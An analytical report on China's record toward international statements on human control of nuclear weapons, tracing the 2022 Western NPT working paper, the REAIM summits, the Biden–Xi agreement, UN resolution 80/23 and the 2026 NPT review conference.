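# China and multilateral statements on human control of nuclear weapons

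## What human control of nuclear weapons means and where states discuss it

Human control of nuclear weapons is the principle that people, not automated systems, make and carry out the decision to use them. Several international texts have stated it since 2022, mostly in relation to artificial intelligence, but China has not supported them consistently. The United States, the United Kingdom and France made a similar commitment in a 2022 paper without China. In September 2024 China sent a delegation to a summit in Seoul on military AI but did not endorse the summit's text, which affirmed the principle. Two months later President Xi Jinping affirmed it together with President Joe Biden of the United States. China then abstained in December 2025 when the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution demanding human control. The texts contain different commitments, and a state's absence from a text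 is not always a refusal, which explains some of the inconsistency but not all of it.

### From sensor to launch

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications that a nuclear-armed state uses to detect an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to its forces. The details differ between countries and governments keep most of them secret, but the sequence is roughly the same everywhere: sensors detect something, staff assess it, advisers brief the leadership, someone makes a decision, the order goes out and crews launch. AI could be used at any of these steps, and at most of them a person would still have a role.

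The sensors are mainly satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines and radars that track objects in flight. Machine learning might help to tell a missile's exhaust from a fire or sunlight on cloud, while people still choose what to watch and check that the equipment works. Assessment is harder, because somebody has to judge whether the signals amount to an attack, how large it is and where it is heading. An AI system could merge the feeds and estimate the probability of each reading. Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament diplomat, accepted that such benefits were possible at a forum in New York in November 2026. Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, reports that he named better situational awareness, very fast data processing and more accurate identification of threats. A human assessor adds knowledge from outside the data. In September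 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported a handful of incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with so few.

The next step is advising the leader. An AI system could draft the options, forecast the enemy's reply to each and rank them. Officers and ministers would still question the ranking and add political considerations. The leader, or a small group, then decides whether to use the weapons or wait. A state could also automate this decision by building a system that fires the weapons once certain conditions hold, but every version of the principle rules this out.

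After the decision, staff encode the order and send it to the forces. AI could route the message around damaged networks, match weapons to targets or check that the order is genuine. A crew then authenticates the order and launches. Until it launches, the crew can still refuse or ask for the order again, whereas a fully automated launcher has no one who can do so.

The UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), on which China abstained, contains the fullest official list of what could go wrong: malfunction, intrusion by outsiders, false or misleading outputs, shorter windows for action and response, and automation bias, which usually means people's tendency to trust a machine over their own judgement. Most of these problems would start well before anyone makes a decision. Fausto also made the point about shorter windows.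 Faster analysis could in principle give a leader longer to think, since the warning would arrive sooner, but the fear is that the whole procedure would speed up to match.

### The narrow promise and the broad one

"Human control" can therefore refer to one step in this sequence or to nearly all of it. The narrow promise is only that a human decides whether to use the weapons. Biden and Xi made this promise when they affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024).

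The broad commitment covers what happens before and after a decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), France, the United Kingdom and the United States undertook to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" covers the sensors, assessment and advice that precede a decision, and "executing" covers the transmission of the order and the launch.

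Suppose a state replaces its early-warning analysts with an AI system. The system shows the president a warning of forty incoming missiles and the one retaliatory option it has selected, with four minutes left to act. No officer has looked at the radar tracks. The president approves the option, and software picks the launchers and fires the missiles. The state has kept the narrow promise because a human made the decision, but it has broken the broad one because no human controlled the assessment the president relied on or the launch.

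The narrow promise rules out a machine that starts a nuclear war by itself, but it leaves open whether the president in the example had much of a choice. The broad promise also has gaps. Each state judges for itself which actions are "critical", and "involvement" might mean very little. If the government put just one analyst who has never overruled the system back in the room, it could claim to have kept the broad promise on the assessment. The four minutes would be a problem under a different item in the same 2022 paper, where the three governments say they will keep procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information" in a crisis.

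The 2022 paper never mentions AI. Its wording applies to automation of any kind, whereas the sentence from the Biden–Xi meeting appears in a paragraph about AI. In 2024, the Seoul summit copied the paper's wording unchanged into the nuclear clause of its Blueprint for Action, a text on AI published as REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*. Resolution 80/23 instead demands human "control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems as a whole. It also urges nuclear-weapon states that have not done so to publish policies saying that such systems will not initiate decisions on nuclear use autonomously. None of the four texts provides for inspection, so outsiders would struggle to tell the state in the example from one that had kept its analysts.

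China has endorsed only one of these four texts, the one with the narrow commitment. The United States has accepted both wordings. The commitment Biden agreed to with Xi in November 2024 was narrower than the one his government had made in 2022.

### Where states discuss it

For a long time, governments discussed military AI mainly in terms of autonomous weapons. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, dates wider interest in military AI to 2023, chiefly in the UN General Assembly, the Security Council and the REAIM summits. Nuclear weapons also have older forums, and two leaders can agree on a statement bilaterally. The rules of these settings differ considerably, which affects how much a signature, or the lack of one, shows about a state's position.

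The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has been in force since 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), obliges them to pursue disarmament and forbids all other parties to have nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined. The 191 parties hold a review conference about every five years, and its outcome document needs consensus. Drafting begins in committees. According to SIPRI, when a committee fails to agree, its chair issues a text under the chair's own authority. This happened in all three main committees in 2022. The conference president then tries to write a text that every party can accept. At the 2026 conference, President Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam shortened his draft from 13 pages in the first version to eight in the fifth, but did not put it forward because he saw no consensus.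 It was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed outcome document.

Viet was responsible for the draft. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the five nuclear states, despite their disagreements, worked together to remove specific commitments on reducing the number and role of their weapons. The conference adopted no outcome document. Such a document would have been a political commitment, not an amendment to the treaty. Any party or group of parties can also submit a working paper, which commits only those who submit it. The 2022 paper with the broad promise was a working paper.

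The five nuclear states also hold regular talks among themselves, known as the P5 process, with a rotating chair. The chair calls the meetings and can report on them, but a joint statement needs the agreement of all five governments and also has only political force. China held the chair in late 2024. On 4 December it convened experts from the five states in Dubai to discuss nuclear doctrines, according to documents in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *P5 Conferences* (2026). The Chinese notice of the meeting is a few sentences long and describes the discussion as candid.

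REAIM (Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain) is a series of summits that has been held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. It has no fixed membership. The host governments invite others and steer the drafting; South Korea's co-hosts in 2024 included the Netherlands, Singapore and Kenya, Swissinfo reported. The documents are not legally binding, and each government decides whether to endorse them, either at the summit or later. In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 countries present signed, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Three weeks later, RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40 signatories, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45.

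Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the UN General Assembly, and any of them can propose a draft. Drafts on nuclear weapons normally go first to the First Committee, which deals with disarmament. A text can pass in the Assembly even if nuclear-armed states oppose it, which is impossible at an NPT conference, but it does not bind them. Resolution 80/23 "demands" human control but is legally a recommendation. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* calls the resolution the Assembly's first attempt to deal with the dangers of AI in nuclear command and control.

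The forum with the fewest people is a bilateral summit, where officials of the two governments agree on a sentence and each side then publishes its own unsigned account, called a readout. After the 2024 meeting in Lima, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the US and Chinese leaders had agreed on human control, that the readout would reflect this and that the two countries had never made such a statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn noted that the official Chinese summary made the same point. Matching accounts from both governments are about the strongest evidence available for an unsigned agreement.

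In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that Xi and President Donald Trump had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such an agreement would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but one official's spoken summary is weak evidence of exactly what China accepted.

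### What a missing name can mean

China's name is not on the 2022 paper because three other governments wrote it and submitted it as their own. Nobody circulated a list for further signatures at the conference, so China had nothing to refuse there. The paper does not show whether the three governments had asked China beforehand.

In Seoul, by contrast, China attended but did not sign. Lee's *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military* reported that 96 countries, including China, sent government representatives, and AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that China did not sign the Blueprint. A government that attends without endorsing has seen the text and had the chance to support it, but it does not have to explain its decision. Because the Blueprint covers far more than nuclear weapons, the objection could be to a paragraph on another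 subject or to the forum. Governments can also add their names later, so staying off the list is a continuing choice while the list remains open.

An abstention in the General Assembly is a more deliberate act, because the delegation takes part in the vote and the UN records its position. The Assembly counts only votes for and against in determining a majority, so an abstention does nothing to stop a resolution. Delegations may also explain their positions. At the First Committee's 2025 session, the chair set aside time for explanations before the vote on the nuclear drafts, according to a United Nations transcript. Such an explanation is better evidence of a government's motive than the abstention itself.

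A state that votes against a resolution opposes its text, but may still support human control of nuclear weapons. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* gives the result on resolution 80/23 as 118 in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions, which leaves 22 members that did not vote. China, India and Pakistan abstained. France, the United Kingdom, the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against. The resolution's preamble quotes the broad promise and credits it to France and the United Kingdom, so these two governments voted against a demand for human control that cited their own commitment to it. Their votes are not evidence that they want machines to launch their missiles, and neither is China's abstention, which was a milder act, evidence that China does.

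Consensus drafting can also hide an objection entirely. The first draft of the 2026 NPT outcome document referred to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons, but the last draft did not. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records the change but does not identify who wanted it. InDepthNews (2026) reported that Russia alone had opposed the language on AI in nuclear command and control. States did not vote on the deletion, so there is no official tally to check that report against or to show where China stood.

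## The 2022 Western statement and the talks among the five nuclear states

At the start of 2022 China was still signing statements on nuclear war with the three Western nuclear states. On 3 January the leaders of all five nuclear states pledged to prevent nuclear war and avoid arms races. China Daily published the Chinese Foreign Ministry's text as *Joint statement of the leaders of the five Nuclear-Weapon States* (2022). The leaders called avoiding war among themselves and reducing strategic risks their "foremost responsibilities". They also affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on in 1985.

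The statement does not mention AI. In its most relevant passage, each government says it intends to maintain and strengthen its measures against unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons. A launch caused by a faulty machine would be unintended, but a state could guard against that with better locks or software without keeping a person in charge of any step.

A month earlier, in December 2021, China and the other four nuclear states had submitted a more detailed joint working paper to the NPT review conference, *Strategic risk reduction* (2021) (NPT/CONF.2020/WP.33). Their main worry is that nuclear weapons will be used because a state has misread an opponent's intentions or failed to foresee where its own steps would lead. They recommend regular talks on doctrine, hotlines, advance notice of missile launches, political statements of restraint and tools that "increase time for decision-making".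 They also repeat that they do not target nuclear weapons at each other or at any other state.

AI is missing from this paper too, although wrong assumptions and lost decision time are also among the main dangers people now associate with AI. The five governments also considered group statements a useful way to show restraint. So before the Western paper appeared, China had already accepted much of the reasoning behind a joint pledge on human control, and a format for making one. It had no general objection to signing texts on nuclear risk alongside Western governments.

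The review conference was due to open on 4 January 2022, the day after the leaders' statement, but because of the pandemic the parties postponed it to August, by which time Russia had invaded Ukraine.

### The Western working paper of July 2022

On 29 July 2022, three days before the postponed conference opened, France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted the working paper that contains the broad promise (NPT/CONF.2020/WP.70). The three governments present their principles as ways of carrying out the January leaders' statement. In the same opening paragraph, which Russia could hardly have endorsed, they condemn Russia's "unprovoked and unlawful war of aggression against Ukraine" and call on it to honour the statement it had signed with them.

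The human-control sentence is item vii in a list of nine risk-reduction measures. It begins "Consistent with long-standing policy", so the three governments present the pledge as something they already do. This made the pledge easy for them to make. It would have been harder for China, which would have had to claim a long-standing policy of its own or ask for different wording.

With the next words, "we will maintain", the three governments commit only themselves. Elsewhere in the paper they call on "all relevant states to join us" in ceasing to produce material for nuclear weapons, and after the item on transparency they encourage others "to do likewise". The human-control item contains no such appeal to other states.

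The sentence joins "control" and "involvement" with "and", so a strict reading would require both, and a person merely watching a screen would not be enough. But the paper defines neither word, so a government could choose a looser reading.

The Western sentence covers the steps before and after a decision to use nuclear weapons, but it does not state that a human makes the decision itself. This seems to be implied, since it would make little sense to require people at the radar screens and launch consoles but let a computer make the decision in between. Biden and Xi later made the point explicit.

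The statement refers to "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The word "sovereign" is probably there to prevent any treaty body or other government from claiming a right to review how a president reached such a decision. "Employment" is the military word for use. It is unclear whether the wording also covers steps short of use, such as raising the alert level or moving missiles out of their garrisons. Those steps matter in a crisis because the other side can see them and may respond in kind. A state that let software order a higher alert might argue that it had made no decision about employment.

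A government that signed the paper would also have accepted everything else in it. China's positions from 2021 and 2026 give a fair idea of how much of the rest it could have accepted, though they don't show what it thought in July 2022. The most detailed source is the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026), which lists 25 points that China wanted the 2026 review conference to adopt.

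| Commitment in the Western paper | Where China stood |
|---|---|
| Condemn Russia's war on Ukraine and its nuclear rhetoric | The 25 points do not mention Ukraine |
| Be open about nuclear policy, doctrine and budgets, and publish information on modernisation plans | Transparency should be voluntary and should not harm national security |
| Halt production of fissile material for weapons voluntarily, and start talks on a treaty banning it | Supports talks, only in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva; the 25 points propose no voluntary halt |
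| Conduct no nuclear tests and support the test-ban treaty | Supports the treaty and says it observes a moratorium |
| Consider nuclear use only in extreme circumstances of self-defence | Says it will never use nuclear weapons first |
| Honour existing national assurances to non-nuclear states | Wants a legally binding agreement |
| Aim no nuclear weapons at other states | Agreed in the 2021 joint paper |
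| Give leaders enough time in a crisis | Called for more decision time in the 2021 joint paper |
| Improve secure communication between the five capitals | Supported crisis channels in the 2021 joint paper |

The last three rows would have required little of China, but the rows on transparency and fissile material (the plutonium or highly enriched uranium at the core of a weapon) would have required more. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) reports that China has added roughly a hundred warheads a year since 2023. A state with a growing arsenal reveals more by publishing its plans, and gives up more by ending fissile material production, than a state whose arsenal is already as large as it wants. China would therefore have had reasons to stay out of the 2022 paper even if it fully agreed with item vii.

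The two sides also disagree about what the January statement requires. The Western governments offered their whole list, including human control, as a way of implementing it. China still endorses the statement and asked the 2026 conference to welcome it. But in its working paper, China calls a pledge of no first use, followed by a treaty or joint political statement, the "logical first step" towards implementation.

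### The appeals to China

The Western paper's one general invitation comes before the list of nine measures, where the three governments say that they are "ready to work with others" to identify measures that the review conference could endorse. On that basis, any party could have proposed the human-control sentence for the conference's outcome document. If the drafters had used that sentence without the text around it, China could have endorsed it without also endorsing the paragraph on Ukraine.

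The invitation had no result because the 2022 conference adopted no outcome document. Flatoff and Kimball recall that Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, a dispute unrelated to automation. Because the talks collapsed, China never had to accept or reject human control in a final text. The three governments may have privately asked Beijing for its views before they submitted the paper, or they may have assumed that China would refuse to criticise Russia and never tried.

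The United States made the request publicly and explicitly in May 2024, when Paul Dean, an arms-control official at the State Department, told reporters that it would welcome a statement from China and Russia similar to the one it had made with France and the United Kingdom. He called human control a norm of responsible behaviour and said a commitment to it would be very welcome among the five nuclear states. A separate statement would have been easier for China than signing the 2022 paper, because it would not have committed China to publish its nuclear budgets or to say anything about Ukraine.

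China seems to have turned down a request of this kind at first. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*, a news item published during the Seoul summit in September 2024, says that the White House had previously disclosed that China refused to commit to limits. The item is about AI and nuclear weapons, so the refusal presumably concerned those. But it is a short, secondhand account of what one side said, which makes it poor evidence of the wording American officials proposed. The wording matters because a government that declined the broad promise in the summer could accept the narrow one in the autumn without changing its position.

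That may be what happened. China's clearest answer to Dean's appeal is the narrow promise Xi made with Biden in Lima six months later. Alternatively, China may have changed its mind, or it may have preferred to give the commitment to an American president in person rather than to a State Department official through the press. The dates fit all of these explanations, but they rule out the idea that China was never asked or that it had a fixed objection to the principle.

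### The talks under the Chinese and British chairs

Dean suggested that the five nuclear states take up the subject together, which they could have done through the P5 process. At their conferences in London in 2020 and Paris in 2021, the P5 had already committed to a working group on nuclear doctrines and risk reduction that would include diplomats and military experts. A country's use of software in early warning involves both doctrine and risk, so the group could have discussed AI under either heading without changing its mandate.

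China chaired the experts' meeting in Dubai on 4 December 2024, less than three weeks after the Lima meeting. The Dubai meeting would have been a good opportunity to offer France, Russia and the United Kingdom the sentence that Xi had just agreed with Biden. The short Chinese notice does not show whether anyone raised AI, or who supported or opposed a joint text. Such expert meetings are confidential, and a delegation can raise an idea and drop it without any public record.

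The United Kingdom took over the chair of the five-state talks from China. As one of the three governments behind the 2022 paper, it had an obvious interest in human control, and as chair it could put the subject on the agenda. But a joint statement would also have needed Russia's agreement, and the 2026 review conference suggests that Russia may have been a bigger obstacle than China. The lack of a five-state pledge is therefore not evidence of a Chinese veto. China's list of what it wanted the 2026 conference to welcome included only one joint statement by the five, the one from January 2022.

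Relations among the five were poor throughout this period. Kuramitsu, Shetty and Kimball (2025) reported in *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* that the last preparatory meeting for the review conference ended in May 2025 with little hope of an agreed document the following year. By 2026 the United States was pressing for multilateral talks on arms control and strategic stability that would include China. Flatoff and Kimball report that Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, criticised China's nuclear build-up in his opening statement at the conference and accused China of a prohibited nuclear test in 2020.

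Sun Xiaobo, the head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, gave China's reply in *Statement by Sun Xiaobo, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control* (2026). He dismissed the proposed talks as an attempt by the country with the largest arsenal to shift its responsibilities onto others, and said that China "has no interest in them". The three Western nuclear states repeated the call anyway in a joint statement on 21 May. Sun's speech did support other cooperation among the five, asking them to keep implementing the January 2022 statement and to negotiate a no-first-use treaty. But China would have refused a pledge on human control offered as part of the American package, for reasons that had little to do with AI.

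### The 2026 review conference

China did not state a position on AI and nuclear command in its main speeches and proposals at the conference in New York. Sun's speech in the general debate on 29 April does not mention the subject. Neither does the list of 25 points or the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I* (2026), which China delivered in the committee that deals with nuclear disarmament.

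The omission is a little surprising, because the Chinese texts contain plenty about other technology. Sun attacked the planned American missile defence system, Golden Dome. The committee statement criticises low-yield nuclear weapons, and the 25 points include a demand that "the relevant country" stop deploying missile defences that upset the strategic balance. All of these are complaints about the United States, whereas any rule on AI in nuclear command would also apply to China's own forces.

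The list of 25 points does not cover quite all of China's position. In the introduction, China also asks the conference to take up several working papers from the preparatory meetings, including one on reducing nuclear risks and one on no first use. Even so, the Foreign Ministry drew up the list "in light of the latest developments", a year and a half after Xi had affirmed human control in Lima. It could easily have included that affirmation in the list but did not.

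The subject came up without prompting from China. On 6 May Viet, the conference president, circulated his first draft, which called for the effective maintenance of human control over nuclear weapons at all times. According to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026), many states supported this language. Several found it too weak and wanted to require nuclear-weapon states to keep effective human control over decisions on nuclear use at all times. Several also complained that the draft did not adequately address AI in command, control and communications.

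The proposed change would alter the meaning of the president's wording. "Human control over nuclear weapons" could refer to the guards, locks and codes that keep a warhead out of the wrong hands, which the 2022 Western paper covers in a separate item. A state might satisfy that wording by keeping its warheads secure, yet still automate much of the decision to use them. The states that wanted more asked for human control over decisions on use, which is close to what Biden and Xi had affirmed. China would have found it hard to object to the substance of that request, although it might have disliked having the conference impose it as a duty.

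The language on human control had broad support. Sethi and Samudra name Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland, South Korea and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, among those that endorsed some version of it. Cambodia added that no state can delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system. China's published requests at this stage concerned other matters. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster's international channel, reported on 13 May that China wanted the document to call on nuclear-weapon states to give up any idea of keeping their weapons permanently. China also backed "practical measures" to prevent nuclear war and a successor to New START, the US–Russian treaty limiting strategic weapons that had expired in February.

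*One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) records that the second revision still called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times" of human control and for steps to reduce the risks from AI. The third revision, which Viet circulated on 21 May, dropped the language on human control. Instead, the nuclear-weapon states were to hold "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies", one item in a longer list of topics.

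Viet cut the reference to human control while shortening the whole draft. The third revision had 45 operative paragraphs, down from 93 in the second, and Elbahtimy notes that the passage on risk reduction lost its detail. The second revision had urged the nuclear-weapon states to keep their forces at the lowest feasible level of alert and to agree on notifications and exchanges of data. The third only called on them to "explore voluntary measures". As president, Viet needed a shorter and less controversial text, and he might have dropped human control for those reasons alone, but there are reports of a specific objection.

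Sethi and Samudra write that Russia called the reference unnecessary and that the text was then dropped. InDepthNews reported that Russia alone objected, which is consistent with their account. Calling the reference unnecessary could mean that Russia did not want the restriction, or that it thought every nuclear state already kept humans in control and needed no reminder. The Western governments had made a similar point about themselves in 2022, when they called human control long-standing policy, but they saw that as a reason to put the promise in writing.

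Sethi and Samudra see more than a Russian objection in the deletion. They point out that Mexico's resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee had asked for human control the previous autumn, and they conclude that the nuclear-armed states as a group want to leave the question unsettled so they can use it as a bargaining chip. This goes well beyond their evidence. They name one objector, and China and the United States had both affirmed a version of the principle in 2024. It is also hard to see what any of the five would have received in exchange for accepting the clause. The simpler explanation is that one of them objected and the others did not think the clause was important enough to insist on.

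China's silence is hard to interpret because, under the consensus rule, one determined objector can block a clause. If China disliked the human-control language, it had nothing to gain by objecting after Russia had, and something to lose by contradicting what Xi had said in Lima. If China liked the language, it could have defended it, but Sethi and Samudra do not name China among the supporters, though their list gives examples and may be incomplete. On balance, the reports suggest that China was either indifferent or quietly content to let Russia object, but they give no good way to tell which.

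Some of the surrounding changes did suit China. Elbahtimy found a new clause in the third revision stating that "there are no one-size-fits-all measures" for reducing strategic risks. In its list of 25 points, China similarly asks the conference to stress that no transparency or risk-reduction measures are universally applicable, and its statement in the disarmament committee uses the phrase "no one size fits all" about transparency. China therefore probably helped shape the passage from which the reference to human control disappeared, although another government could have asked for the clause. By the last draft, the references to a voluntary halt in producing fissile material were also missing or weaker.

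Other changes went against China. According to the United Nations, the points that Viet had removed or weakened by the fourth revision included no first use, a successor to New START, and the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. China had argued for all three, so it evidently could not dictate the disarmament section. The loss of the human-control clause was therefore not clearly a Chinese victory, and the edits alone do not show who besides Russia wanted it removed.

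The decisive bargaining took place in private, so there are no public minutes that might settle the question. *Ripping Out the Roots of the Atomic Bomb* (2026), from NPT News in Review, a newsletter by campaigners who followed the conference, explains that civil society had no access to the debates in the subsidiary bodies or to the talks with the committee chairs and the president. Outsiders know about the final cuts from successive drafts and from what diplomats chose to tell reporters.

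China was not the only nuclear state that let the human-control clause go without a public struggle. On the final day of the 2026 conference, the American delegate said that the United States had been "prepared to join the consensus document that was produced in revision 4", according to the United Nations. That document had no human-control clause of any kind, although the United States had written the broad promise with two allies in 2022 and had asked China and Russia to match it in 2024. American diplomats had put their effort into the paragraph on Iran, the main subject of the dispute that ended the conference. A different administration was in office by then, and the United States may still have held the policy without insisting that every document repeat it.

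In its closing remarks, China regretted the lack of consensus and opposed an American proposal to adopt the paragraphs on the treaty's review process as a separate decision, because it did not want the package split up. The next preparatory meeting will be in 2028. The next review conference, the earliest that could adopt a clause on human control, will be in 2031.

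## The REAIM summits and the American declaration on military AI

The nuclear clause that Viet cut from the NPT draft in May 2026 had appeared earlier in texts on military AI. The United States included it in a declaration in February 2023 and removed it nine months later. South Korea and its co-hosts included it in the Seoul REAIM text in 2024. China did not endorse the Seoul text or either version of the American declaration. Among the American and REAIM texts, it endorsed only the earliest REAIM text, which does not mention nuclear weapons.

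### The Hague, February 2023

The Netherlands held the first REAIM summit on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. It ended with a non-binding Call to Action, which about 60 countries endorsed, including China and the United States. The hosts had not invited Russia.

Much of the Call to Action describes the risks of adopting military AI too slowly, which may leave an army behind, or too early and without enough testing, which may cause accidental harm. The governments also stress international law, human oversight and human responsibility for decisions, and invite each other to write national strategies. Human oversight of military AI ought to include AI in nuclear forces, but the wording is so general that a government could endorse it without considering its nuclear weapons.

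China's endorsement is therefore weak evidence of its views on nuclear weapons, but better evidence of its attitude to the forum. At the 2023 summit, China's representative, Tan Jian, warned against using AI to seek absolute military advantage and argued for working through the United Nations. China endorsed the Dutch and South Korean text even though it already preferred the UN. Either that preference had grown stronger by the Seoul summit or China objected to something in the later text.

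### The clause the United States wrote and dropped

On the second day of the summit, Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control, presented a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a list of twelve practices that the United States wanted other countries to adopt. The second practice, after compliance with international law, repeated the broad promise from the 2022 working paper but changed "we will maintain" to "States should maintain", so that it applied to every state and not just those that had written the paper. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so the item had no practical content for them. China does have them, and its main rival was asking it to adopt that rival's own formula.

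American officials then discussed the text with other governments, and Vice President Kamala Harris announced the results in London on 1 November 2023. The final version has ten measures and no nuclear clause. The February text said military personnel should exercise appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment, when developing and using AI. The final version kept the call for appropriate care but dropped the phrase about human judgment. That phrase comes from the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which has required human judgment over the use of force since 2012, so the United States had not abandoned the principle. The negotiators seem to have cut whatever made the list harder to accept.

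The November declaration still calls for armed forces to use AI within a responsible human chain of command and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Neither safeguard is a good substitute for the nuclear clause, because a general can be responsible for a system that nobody supervises from minute to minute, and switching off the software does not recall a ballistic missile after launch.

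The declaration does not explain the deletion. Most likely, the clause was of little use to a coalition made up almost entirely of countries without nuclear weapons. Some of those countries may have disliked it because its reference to "sovereign decisions" on nuclear use can imply that such decisions are legitimate. The United States may also have preferred to pursue the matter directly with the nuclear states, as Paul Dean did publicly six months later when he asked China and Russia for a matching statement. His appeal makes it unlikely that the Biden administration dropped the clause because it no longer wanted the commitment.

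The clause would have been a real commitment for a nuclear-armed state. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear launch systems, found some evidence, even among policymakers, that such systems can make nuclear threats more credible or effective. An automated system cannot back down, which makes it more frightening than a leader who might. If that is right, a state gives up some bargaining power when it promises to keep a human in charge, and it would want its rivals to make the same promise. The study suggests international agreements as one remedy. Its evidence concerns automation of the launch decision itself, which even the narrow promise forbids, and does not show that a state would gain the same leverage from automating early warning or targeting.

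China joined neither version. Its absence from the February text means little, because that text was closer to a proposal than to a document open for signature. The November text had a list of endorsers, which grew to more than fifty governments by the end of 2024, and the endorsers began meeting in Maryland in March 2024. By endorsing it, China would have joined a group that the United States had founded and was leading. The nuclear clause cannot explain China's absence from the November text, which no longer contained it.

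### The Blueprint for Action

The second summit, in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, produced the Blueprint for Action, which was longer and more specific than the Call to Action. Officials there described it as more action-oriented. About 60 of the 96 countries that sent government representatives endorsed it, including the United States. China was one of more than 30 that did not.

The nuclear clause comes at the end of the fifth paragraph, in a section on how AI affects international peace and security. The paragraph first warns that AI might help states or terrorists acquire weapons of mass destruction, then calls for AI to support disarmament and arms control rather than hinder them. It then calls for human control, in the wording of the 2022 paper, and adds that none of this prejudices the eventual goal of a world free of nuclear weapons.

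The last phrase does not appear in the 2022 working paper or the American draft. It addresses the concern that the clause treats nuclear use as acceptable as long as a person orders it. China officially supports complete nuclear disarmament, so it had no obvious reason to object to the phrase. The language on proliferation is not awkward for China either. If anything in the paragraph was an obstacle, it was probably the word "informing", which has no counterpart in the sentence Biden and Xi affirmed two months later.

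The Blueprint also has many provisions that are not about nuclear weapons. *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems*, a study of how people understand human control of weapons, quotes its general provision on "human judgment and control over the use of force", which applies to drones and artillery as much as to missiles. Under the Blueprint, personnel should be able to understand and trace what an AI system produces. It also encourages testing, legal review and measures to build confidence between states. A government that keeps its military programmes secret might dislike several of these provisions, though the wording is loose. For instance, the Blueprint calls for "appropriate" human involvement, and each government decides what is appropriate.

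Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so nearly all of the governments that did not endorse the Seoul document had none of their own to control. They must have held back because of the other provisions, the forum or slow procedures at home. China may still have objected to the nuclear clause, but its failure to endorse the document is weak evidence that it did.

### What officials said about China's choice

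China's foreign ministry did not explain the decision. When reporters asked, the spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China had sent a delegation at the hosts' invitation and set out its principles on governing AI. She described the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, as a systematic account of China's position, and said China would remain open and constructive in working with others. She did not criticise the Blueprint or mention nuclear weapons.

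Her answer may hint that China would rather promote its own text than endorse someone else's. It may also have been a way to avoid discussing the government's reasons. The second reading seems at least as likely, because if China had objected to the forum on principle, she could easily have said so then.

The hosts did not explain China's choice either. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said it was necessary to be realistic and that the whole world would never be on board. He treated this as a general problem, asking how countries that accept limits should deal with those that do not. The South Korean defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, opened the summit by calling military AI a double-edged sword and compared a Ukrainian drone that used AI to David's slingshot. There is no sign that this comparison affected China's decision, though the Chinese delegation might have disliked it because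 of China's ties with Russia.

The link between China's decision and the nuclear clause came mainly from the press. AFP put the clause in its headline, *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons*, and reported below it that China had not signed, so a reader could easily conclude that China had rejected the clause. GZERO Media had a better basis for the link, because China had reportedly refused the Americans earlier. But that refusal came in separate talks with the United States and does not show what the Chinese delegation disliked in Seoul.

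China accepted the principle of human control of nuclear weapons at the Lima meeting that November. This makes the press account less likely but doesn't rule it out, since China could still have objected to the Blueprint's broader wording. China has not endorsed the Blueprint since then, even though accepting the principle would no longer have been embarrassing after Lima.

### A Coruña and the American withdrawal

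At the third summit, in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, the United States joined China in not signing the outcome document. About 41 per cent of the countries present signed at the summit, compared with more than 60 per cent in Seoul, and later signatures did not raise the share to Seoul's level. The signatories included France, Germany, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

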